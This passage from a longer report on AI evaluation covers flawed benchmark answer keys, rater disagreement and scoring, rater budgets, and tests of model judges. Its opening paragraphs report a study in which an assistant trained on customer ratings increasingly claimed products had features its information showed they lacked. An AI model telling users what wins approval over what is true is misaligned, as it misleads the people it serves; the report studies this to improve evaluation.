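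A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what an assistant told customers about the cheapest product before and after training on immediate ratings. After training, the share of cases in which it claimed that the product had the desired feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed that this was false, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information. The share also rose when the product did have the feature, from 87.5% to 97.8%. If these three situations are equally common, the share of its positive claims that its information supported fell from 73% to 39%.

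This is a clear example of training for approval at the expense of truth, but the researchers deliberately had the simulated customer rate claims it couldn't check. Human raters may be more suspicious of an assistant that praises everything.

### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on different rewards and give all of them the information needed to answer correctly. One copy would learn from the verdicts of people who had limited time, and another from verified answers. A third could learn from people who had checked the answer or seen its consequences. New raters would then judge answers from all the copies and the original model without knowing which model wrote each one.

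The researchers would need to report the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted by raters, as well as the false positive rate. If only the false positive rate rose, training might just have removed the obvious errors. Comparing the copies on questions they all got wrong would help distinguish this from better persuasion. Raters' acceptance of right answers would also show whether they had become worse judges or just more trusting.

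Such a study would have to be large, because accurate models make few errors. Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50% with 80% probability takes nearly 400 wrong answers from each version, by the standard formula for independent verdicts. A model with 72% accuracy would have to answer about 1,400 questions to produce that many. Varying how much time the raters who train the model have, and whether they can consult sources, would test the argument's central premise that training exploits what raters can't check. If the premise is right, the effect of training on false positives should shrink when those raters have more time and better sources.

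## How answer keys are written and how often they are wrong

The people who write a benchmark's answer key sometimes make mistakes. If the key is wrong, a model loses credit for the right answer and gets credit for giving the same wrong answer. Benchmark authors try to prevent this by choosing questions carefully and having other people check the answers.

### Three ways to write a key

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer that will not change over time. One person wrote each question and its answer, with a link to the evidence. A second person answered it without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two matched. To estimate how many errors remained, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and 94.4% of those answers matched the key. Half of the mismatches were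 errors by that person or the automatic grader. The other half came from problems with the questions, such as websites giving conflicting answers, so OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

That estimate could miss an error that all three people took from the same website. The selection also leaves out questions that are ambiguous, vague or contested, or that need more than a short answer. A model could do very well on SimpleQA and still give the misleading reply about abortion, in which every statement followed from the study.

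GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are too specialized to look up easily. People who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions. Another specialist in the same field answered each question before seeing the key, then read the writer's explanation and suggested changes. After any revision, a second specialist answered it too. These specialists chose the key's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes they recognized afterwards. Skilled people from other fields, who could search the web, scored 34%.

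The 74% may overstate the key's accuracy. A specialist who has just read a persuasive explanation might give up a right answer, as people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did about half the time when a single adviser argued against them. A stricter subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps only the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. Its key should be more reliable, but it leaves out questions on which specialists disagree for good reasons.

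No single answer can serve as the key for open-ended advice. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging replies in 5,000 conversations about health. A model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each reply meets, and OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But that comparison covers only whether a reply meets a given criterion, and another physician might have written different criteria. A reply also earns nothing for sound advice that the criteria don't mention. OpenAI also made a smaller version with 34 general criteria, each of which applies to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it was relevant. That version depends less on one physician's opinion, but it leaves out most of the details specific to each conversation.

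Even a one-word answer can be right without being in the key. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues. The experiments produced 18,866 different answers that did not match the key, too many to check by hand. The researchers therefore reviewed every answer that occurred at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored all the experiments. This took much less work than checking every answer, but a valid word that occurred less often may still count as wrong.

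### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark from 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them from practice exams and other free sources online, so any mistakes in those sources carried over into the answer key.

In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to find some of these mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the one in the key. The table shows the outcomes for these 69 questions.

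| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found the key wrong | 34 |
| Yue and Vance found the key wrong | 29 |
| Unresolved | 6 |

The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' answer was right in 61. One of the remaining two cases had no fully correct option, and in the other, experts chose a third option.

The first 34 cases are the best evidence because reviewers in a separate project found those errors. The other 29 are weaker evidence if their reviewers knew that 12 models had rejected the key, since that could have swayed them. In some cases, anyone can check the reasoning. One question asked what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the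 same. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and the purchase adds to consumption exactly what the import subtracts from net exports.

Correcting the 61 keys would raise every model's score by 1.1 percentage points. It would not change the ranking of the 12 models, since they all gave the same answers to these questions, but a model that scored 93% would have about a sixth fewer apparent mistakes.

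Looking for keys that every model disagrees with also misses many wrong keys. Of the 5,406 questions, 85 had keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys, or 40%. If this method found the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it found would imply a total of about 160, or 3% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, because errors that human reviewers notice are likely to be easier for models to detect too.

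*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. This figure is higher partly because it includes unclear questions and other faults as well as wrong keys. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions the reviewers examined, including wrong keys in 30% and unclear questions in 15%. The reviewers did not always agree about which virology questions were faulty (kappa was 0.67).

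The same paper reports that models sometimes gave the key's answer to faulty questions, possibly because they had memorized the questions during training. This could be one reason unanimity misses so many errors, since a model that has memorized a wrong answer from the key will not disagree with the key.

*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) points out that checking every question by hand is expensive, so most authors rarely revise a benchmark after its release. The paper proposes ranking questions by how strange the models' results on them are. For example, a question that strong models miss more often than weak ones probably has something wrong with it. Experts then review the most suspicious questions first. In tests on nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions they reviewed this way were flawed, according to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the paper. This method does not need the models to be unanimous,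 so it could find some errors that Yue and Vance's method misses.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, has 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. It includes only questions that leading models failed to answer. This rule keeps the benchmark difficult, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys.

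Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and that the models correctly answer 90% of the rest. The rule then admits only 95 of the 950 sound questions but nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because right answers to the faulty questions are marked wrong. About a third of the admitted questions (50 out of 145) would have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the submissions.

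Experts therefore had to check the admitted questions especially carefully, but their instructions did not require them to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research, later had specialists check a sample of the biology and chemistry questions. It estimated that published research contradicted the key's answer to 29% of these questions, give or take 3.7 percentage points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key's answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, each of which decayed within about a millisecond. It is doubtful whether those atoms count as part of the Earth, and oganesson might not be a gas.

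The organizers had already invited the public to report errors and cut the set from 3,000 questions to 2,500. After FutureHouse's criticism, they reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with the key on about 18%. The figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count against a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting disagreement. Experts do often disagree about complex health questions, as the organizers pointed out, so those questions may not belong in a benchmark with one right answer each. The organizers also announced a version that they would keep updating.

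Another group of researchers checked the questions and corrected many of the faulty ones. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors. Early models scored below 10% on this benchmark, so errors of this size could hide much of a model's ability.

### When agreement between models counts against a key

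After Yue and Vance's results, it is tempting to treat any unanimous vote against a key as proof that the key is wrong. But the strength of this evidence depends on how often models agree on a wrong answer when the key is right:

P(key is wrong, given a unanimous vote against it) = w × h / (w × h + (1 − w) × s)

Here w is the share of keys that are wrong, h is the chance that all the models choose the same other option when the key is wrong, and s is the chance that they do so when the key is right. For the MMLU questions, w is about 3% and h about 40%, by the estimates above. The models all chose the same other option for at most six of the roughly 5,250 questions with correct keys, so s is at most about 0.11%. When all the models choose the same other option, the probability that the key is wrong is therefore at least 92%, close to the 63 out of 69 from which these numbers come. If s were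 2%, as it might be for harder questions, the probability would be only 38%.

If models made their mistakes independently, s would be practically zero with 12 models, but they don't. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Wrong keys inflate the 64–74% figure, because two models that both give the right answer then appear to share a mistake. Still, the paper describes the 134 questions on which the models unanimously disagreed with the key only as candidates for review.

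Models can share a mistake because they learned it from the same text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions about published texts that officials had later corrected. On three questions, all five models gave the uncorrected answer. For example, they all answered that a certain test for plastic that touches food is not mandatory. That matched the original text of an EU regulation, but the corrected text makes the test mandatory. If a benchmark had based its key on the corrected regulation, all five models would have disagreed with the key even though it was correct.

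Shared mistakes also become more common as questions get harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions, apparently from one model at a time. When all eight agreed, their shared answer contradicted the key on 13.4% of questions in MedQA, a widely used set, and on 79.0% in the much harder MedXpertQA. Some keys may be wrong, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

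The researchers also tried to distinguish correct agreed answers from wrong ones by searching for evidence against the agreed answer and asking again. On three of the sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0–26.5% of the cases where it had contradicted the key, and in 3.3–5.5% of those where it had matched. Simply instructing the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 agreed answers.

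A vote is even weaker evidence if the models have seen each other's answers. In one test in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), consultation raised the share of medical questions with a unanimous vote from 72.3% to 94.9%, and the share with a unanimous vote for a wrong answer from 14.6% to 25.9%. Yue and Vance's method would have flagged many more keys after consultation, and most of those keys would presumably have been correct.

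When every model misses a question, the answer key is more likely to be faulty if the models agree on another answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models had all missed in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found that the key was usually right. But on seven of the questions, at least 36 of the models had chosen the same option, and in six of those cases the key was wrong or several options were correct.

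*From Small to Large* (2026) identified 94 questions in a medical benchmark that all 12 models missed and on which at least eight chose the same option. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the answer keys without seeing the other models' answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, examined every objection. The objection stood for 59 of the 94 questions, and for 45 of them the reviewer chose the same answer as most of the models. No clinician had ruled on these cases, and the auditor may share the other models' mistakes, so 59 is not a reliable count of faulty questions.

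The same audit covered 445 questions on which the four leading models had disagreed. It upheld objections to 60 of them, but only four had wrong keys and two had outdated ones. The other 54 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, or had a second answer that was just as defensible, so changing the key would not fix them. Removing all 125 questions with upheld objections raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and hardly changed the ranking.

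Careful selection reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious questions from GPQA Diamond by hand. It found independent evidence that the answer key was wrong for one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third's only flaw was that it listed the same wrong option twice.

The safest use of agreement between models is to decide which questions people should check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the original exam materials for every statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. It confirmed two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. Most of the other questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model had not seen. Replacing the keys with the models' most common answers would have corrected the two wrong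 keys but made several correct ones wrong.

### Keys made of expert judgment

A reviewer can check an answer key about GDP against a definition, but a key for which research project is more worthwhile has to rely on people's opinions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark with such a key to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems less dangerous.

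Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and recruited 10 safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues tested the resulting labels by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had discussed the proposals separately.

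At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised preferences. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, and higher still if they had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues used only such preferences for the benchmark and limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

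The researchers' recorded discussions help explain why they disagreed so much. A language model sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different factual expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
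| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal should answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or missing knowledge, which a conversation can correct. Nearly half came from different expectations or priorities, which a conversation is less likely to settle. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal, and a reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little for a considered opinion.

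On the final pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time (a kappa of 0.54). This estimate covers 85 of the 92 pairs, because the other seven were ties. It would have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if they had removed different pairs when they limited repeated proposals. In most pairs the two proposals answered different prompts, so often no other researcher had scored both. In those cases, the estimate combines one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second, which probably makes agreement look slightly lower than it is.

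Each label also comes from one researcher, and one person supplied 38 of the 92, so a model could gain a lot by learning that person's taste. The selection also leaves out close calls, although choosing between proposals of similar quality is a large part of a research manager's job.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the average was 52%. If all 19 models had been guessing, the best would also have scored about 60% on 92 pairs. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was not just lucky. Seven models scored below 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. With so few pairs, that may be bad luck, but if it happened again with new pairs, it would mean that the model can detect what the researchers care about but ranks the pairs in the opposite order.

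Some of the models' failures came from how they interpreted the task. Under the rubric, researchers were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. The models were given the same rubric but often relied on the prompt anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more matches for a typical model.

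None of these scores show whether the researchers were right about the proposals. For some research skills, experiments can provide a better key. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models and 24 human experts design a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Improving a measurable result is a different skill from choosing which problem to work on, so this does not contradict the results from TASTE. Carrying out a random sample of the TASTE proposals would show whether the ones that researchers preferred produce better research.

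## Scoring models when raters disagree

The answer key for TASTE kept only preferences that researchers held firmly. A benchmark builder who keeps disputed items has to decide how to score models on them. Suppose that ten raters judge whether a comment is offensive, and six say yes. Model A predicts that 60% of raters will say yes, and model B predicts that all of them will. The majority vote is "yes", so both models score 100% on accuracy, even though only model A predicted the split correctly. The absolute error in the predicted share of raters who say yes captures this difference, since it is 0 for model A and 0.4 for model B.

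Accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order. If model C predicts that 45% of raters will say yes, its prediction is much closer to the real split than model B's. But 45% is less than half, so the prediction counts as a "no" and model C's accuracy is 0%.

### Comparing a prediction with the raters' distribution

The raters' distribution is the share of raters who chose each option. One way to compare a model's prediction with it is cross-entropy:

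cross-entropy = −(p₁ log₂ q₁ + p₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

Here each p is the share of raters who chose an option and each q is the share the model predicted. Another is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their midpoint m:

distance = √(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)), where KL(p, m) = p₁ log₂(p₁/m₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/m₂) + …

For model B, the midpoint between 60/40 and 100/0 is 80/20. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

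| Model | Predicted "yes" | Accuracy | Absolute error | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | Infinite | 0.49 |
| C | 45% | 0% | 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.13 |

Model B's cross-entropy is infinite because it assigned zero probability to an answer that four raters gave. If it had predicted 99% instead of 100%, its cross-entropy would be 2.67. This measure suits an evaluator who considers overconfidence a serious fault. Its lowest possible value (0.97 here) rises as raters become more divided, so a high value may only reflect their disagreement. The Jensen-Shannon distance is easier to compare between questions because a perfect prediction always scores 0.

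The evaluator also has to get a distribution from the model. They can ask it to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, read the probability it assigns to each option, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. These methods can give very different results. A model might answer "yes" every time but estimate that 40% of people would say no.

### When matching the raters is the wrong target

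Matching the raters' distribution makes sense when no verdict is more correct than the others and the evaluator wants to know how people would judge something. For example, a website might want to predict what share of its users will find a post offensive. The raters then need to resemble those users, and their verdicts need to reflect what they think. Forcing raters to choose can distort the distribution, as the Edison example showed.

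On a factual question, the same target rewards a model for copying people's mistakes. Suppose 40% of raters believe the Great Wall is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. A model that gives this false claim a probability of 40% gets the best possible cross-entropy, 0.97. A model that gives it only 1% gets a worse score, 2.67, although its estimate is closer to the truth. The two models would get equal accuracy as long as most raters were right. It is better to check the fact and score both models against the right answer.

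Predicting a distribution is also different from giving a good answer. Suppose six out of ten raters found a comment offensive. If a chatbot told six out of ten users that the comment was offensive and the other four that it wasn't, its answers would match the raters' distribution, but none of those users would learn that people disagree about the comment.

### More items or more raters per item

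A benchmark builder with a fixed budget has to choose between rating more items (N) and having more people rate each item (K). In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare this choice to judging a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could each try the same 50 meals. Both require 1,000 meals, but the second gives more information about particular dishes.

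If the aim is to estimate a model's average score, more items are usually better. When each rating comes from a different person, the uncertainty in the average is

variance of the average = V₁/N + V₂/(N × K)

where V₁ is how much items differ in quality and V₂ is how much raters differ about the same item. With a fixed budget, N × K stays the same, so adding raters per item only makes the first term larger. If V₁ and V₂ are both 1, then 1,000 items with one rating each give a standard error of 0.045, while 50 items with 20 ratings each give 0.145.

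Measures based on the raters' distribution behave differently, because a few raters give a poor estimate of it. Suppose that 60% of all potential raters would call a comment offensive, and a model predicts 60%. With five raters, its average absolute error would be 0.17, because the observed share can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. With 100 raters, the error would be 0.04. The noise also hides differences between models. A model that predicted 70% would have an average error of 0.20 with five raters, only 0.03 worse than the perfect model. With 100 raters, the difference would be about 0.06.

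#### How many ratings are enough

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulated this choice. The researchers fitted a statistical model to real ratings, then used it to generate artificial raters and two artificial models. One model answered with the same probabilities as the raters. The other's probabilities were a mix of 70% the raters' and 30% random noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest budget at which a significance test would show that the first model was better.

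The table gives that budget for two measures, with the number of raters per item that produced the clearest result. Total variation is the absolute error summed over all options, so model B would score 0.8 in the earlier example.

| Ratings | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
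| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness of comments (D3CODE) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, changes of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that, for every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough on at least one measure, and that the smallest sufficient total almost always involves more than ten raters per item. Accuracy is an exception, as one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. With many responses per item, even the worse model's most common answer usually matches the raters' most common answer, so the models' difference in accuracy shrinks.

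The large numbers of raters for total variation should not be taken literally, because dividing the budgets by them leaves only one to eight items per benchmark. So few items were enough in the simulation because the noise made the worse model worse in the same way on every item. A real model might recognize insults but miss sarcasm, and eight comments would not reveal that. The best number of raters also depended on the statistic. With the same budgets, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item, not 40 to 240.

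The number of ratings needed also depends on how much the two models differ. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations for ratings on a numerical scale, with smaller differences between the models. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to detect a difference in absolute error. As a rule of thumb, halving the difference between two models quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it.

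Homan and colleagues also explain why some measures benefit less from extra raters. One of their measures counts the items on which one model comes closer to the raters than the other. If the first model's error on an item is 0.10 and the second's is 0.12, the first wins. If a new group of raters changed the first model's error to 0.11, the first would still win. Extra raters make the estimate of each error more precise but often leave the winner unchanged, so this measure benefits more from extra items.

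One rating per item can be enough to show which model predicts people's ratings better, if the models output probabilities. An evaluator can compute cross-entropy against the single rating for each item. Averaged over many items, this gives the same expected score as using every potential rater's opinion. Measuring how divided people are about a particular comment does require more raters, which Korn and Welty write are the only way to capture the full variation in opinion.

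#### When the same people rate many items

*Forest vs Tree* simulated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one rater usually judges many items, and a strict rater will be strict about most of them. The ratings then contain less independent information than the same number of ratings from different people.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, took this into account. They repeatedly drew samples of items and raters from real data instead of generating artificial raters. In one version they ignored who had given each rating, and in the other they kept each rater's judgments together. For the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, they sampled whole batches. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget, with the best number of raters per item in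 brackets.

| Dataset and measure | Ignoring who gave each rating | Keeping each rater's judgments together |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, absolute error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, Jensen-Shannon distance | 500 (10) | 1,000 (10) |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES, absolute error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, Jensen-Shannon distance | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |

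For toxicity, the required budget rose two- to fivefold. For DICES, it stayed the same on these measures, but the evidence was weaker at that budget and the distribution-based measures needed more raters per conversation. The researchers tested only certain budgets, such as 1,000 and 2,500, so they could have missed smaller increases.

They also repeated the analysis with 20% noise instead of 30%, which made the two models harder to tell apart. When they kept raters' judgments together, even 50,000 ratings were not enough to show a difference in accuracy between the models on DICES, while showing a difference in absolute error took 2,500.

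The DICES figures also conflict with *Forest vs Tree*, in which one rater per conversation worked best for accuracy and 1,000 ratings were enough. In the follow-up, 40 raters worked best and 5,000 ratings were needed, even when the analysis left out who had given them. The two studies generated ratings and added noise in different ways, so it is hard to say which study's figures are closer to the truth. A benchmark builder who plans to use majority labels should therefore run a pilot rather than assume that one rater per item is enough.

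#### Why one rating per item worked for translations

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) contradicts the advice to use more than ten raters. The researchers had professional translators mark the errors in translations by more than a dozen systems. The systems had translated 181 documents into German and Chinese, and three people rated every translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by selecting some of these ratings.

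They judged each study design by how often a repeat would confirm its results. A repeat confirmed a study if every significant difference between two systems pointed in the same direction the second time. By this standard, rating n documents once each was consistently more reliable than rating half as many twice.

The studies are compatible because they measured different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score, and the variance formula favors more items for that purpose. Pandita and colleagues found the greatest need for extra raters when they compared distributions. Riley and colleagues also used trained, expert translators as raters, and they warn that their advice may not suit other raters. They compared only one rating with two, so their results don't show much about the benefits of ten or 100 ratings.

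A benchmark builder who only needs to rank models by average quality should therefore usually spend the budget on more items. Learning how opinion divides on each item requires many raters per item. For majority labels, it is less clear how to split the budget, because the DICES results conflict.

Riley and colleagues also found that, at no extra cost, having the same person rate every system's translation of a document made the results much more reliable than assigning translations at random. For German, they were about twice as reliable. If the rater is harsh, all the systems lose points on that document, so the comparison between them stays fair.

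### Scoring agreed and disputed questions separately

A benchmark can also use different measures for different questions. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) did this with 300 TikTok posts about a state election in Saxony, Germany, all of which the platform had removed. People answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. Two of the questions had a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667: whether the post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). For these, the researchers compared the models' answers with the majority label.

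Agreement was lower on whether the post was intolerant (0.48), entertaining (0.55) or thought-provoking (0.38). For these questions, the researchers used a form of the Brier score (the average squared error) to compare the share of people who said yes with the share of a model's five answers that were yes. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Intolerant | Entertaining | Thought-provoking |
|---|---|---|---|
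| Gemma 3 4B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models do best when people agree, but medium-sized ones often do better when people disagree. Their evidence is mixed. The medium-sized model in each family did best on the question about intolerance, but the largest Qwen model did best on the other two disputed questions. On questions where people agreed, the medium-sized Gemma model did as well as the largest one.

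By this measure, a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25 at worst, and all six models did worse than that when judging whether a post was entertaining. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them too confident. If a model gives the same answer all five times, its predicted share of yes answers is 0% or 100%, however divided people are. It might have scored better if the researchers had asked it to estimate the share of people who would say yes.

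Ruiz and colleagues sorted questions, not individual posts, so the "agreed" questions still include some posts that divided people. Sorting individual posts would avoid this, but only with enough raters per post. If 60% of people would call a post intolerant and 40% would not, three raters will all agree 28% of the time. With ten raters, that falls to less than 1%. A "high-agreement" set based on three raters per item will include many items that would divide a larger group.

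### Testing whether a model judge can replace people

A benchmark builder who wants to use a model judge instead of people can check how often it agrees with the majority label, but it is hard to tell whether that rate is good enough without knowing how often a typical person agrees with the majority. A rate of 70% would be poor if a typical person's were 90%, but good if it were only 60%.

#### The alternative annotator test

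Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the judge with individual people. It needs at least three human raters and roughly 50 to 100 items. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, it works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining raters chose the same label as the judge, and what share chose the same label as the rater who was set aside.
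2. Count the items on which the judge did at least as well as that rater, and the items on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's result, because people cost more than a model. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than the rater's reduced result. If so, the judge beats that rater.
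5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests so that chance wins do not accumulate.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose the judge agrees with the other raters better than Anna does on 10 of 100 items, worse on 18, and equally well on 72. The judge did at least as well as Anna on 82% of the items, and she did at least as well as the judge on 90%. If Anna is an expert, the allowance reduces her 90% to 70%, and the judge beats her (p is about 0.01). If she is a crowdworker, the allowance reduces it only to 80%, and the judge's lead is not significant. With three raters who all had results like Anna's, the judge would pass as a replacement for experts but not for crowdworkers.

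The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more. But people often hire experts because mistakes would be serious, as in medicine, which is a reason to demand more from the judge. Anyone who uses the test for such a task should consider a smaller allowance.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. On the tenth, which involved choosing the better of two conversations with chatbots, no model passed. Whether a model passed also depended on the question. When judging images of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about color but struggled with questions about shape.

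Like a majority vote, the test can't detect when most raters are wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets the best possible result by always giving the majority label. A judge that repeated all of the majority's mistakes would therefore pass easily, and one that corrected them could fail.

#### When different people rate different items

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with particular people, so the same people have to rate the items. Many datasets do not meet this condition, because each rater judges only a few items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replace individual ratings instead of individual raters. They draw three human ratings for each item, swap one of them for the judge's rating, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. They repeat this many times with different samples of items and ratings. The judge passes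 if, in at least 95% of the samples,

alpha with the judge > alpha without the judge − 0.1 × (1 − alpha without the judge)

For example, swapping in the judge may lower the human raters' alpha by up to 0.04 if it starts at 0.60, and by up to 0.08 if it starts at 0.20.

The researchers tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The number rose to 95 when a judge could pass with any of up to five prompting methods, although extra attempts give a poor judge more chances to pass by luck.

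One dataset of photographs came with independent labels, so the researchers could check whether the test picked accurate judges. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and failed all 36 less accurate combinations. This is good evidence for the test, but photographs of objects usually have a right answer, and disputed questions may not.

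When people disagree a lot, the alternative annotator test becomes harder for a judge to pass because the disagreement adds noise. The newer test becomes easier because disagreement increases the allowance, and a judge that picks labels at random can pass once alpha falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend their test only when people reach an alpha of at least 0.2.

A judge that represents raters well overall may still misrepresent some groups. On the DICES data, four judges passed when the researchers combined all raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group when they tested 13 demographic groups separately. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models, failed among Latinx raters.

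A judge can also make raters look more united than they are. If it always gives the majority label, alpha will rise, which counts as a success under the standard test. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which a judge fails if it raises alpha too much. Neither version can detect errors that the judge shares with people.

#### Do models and people struggle with the same items?

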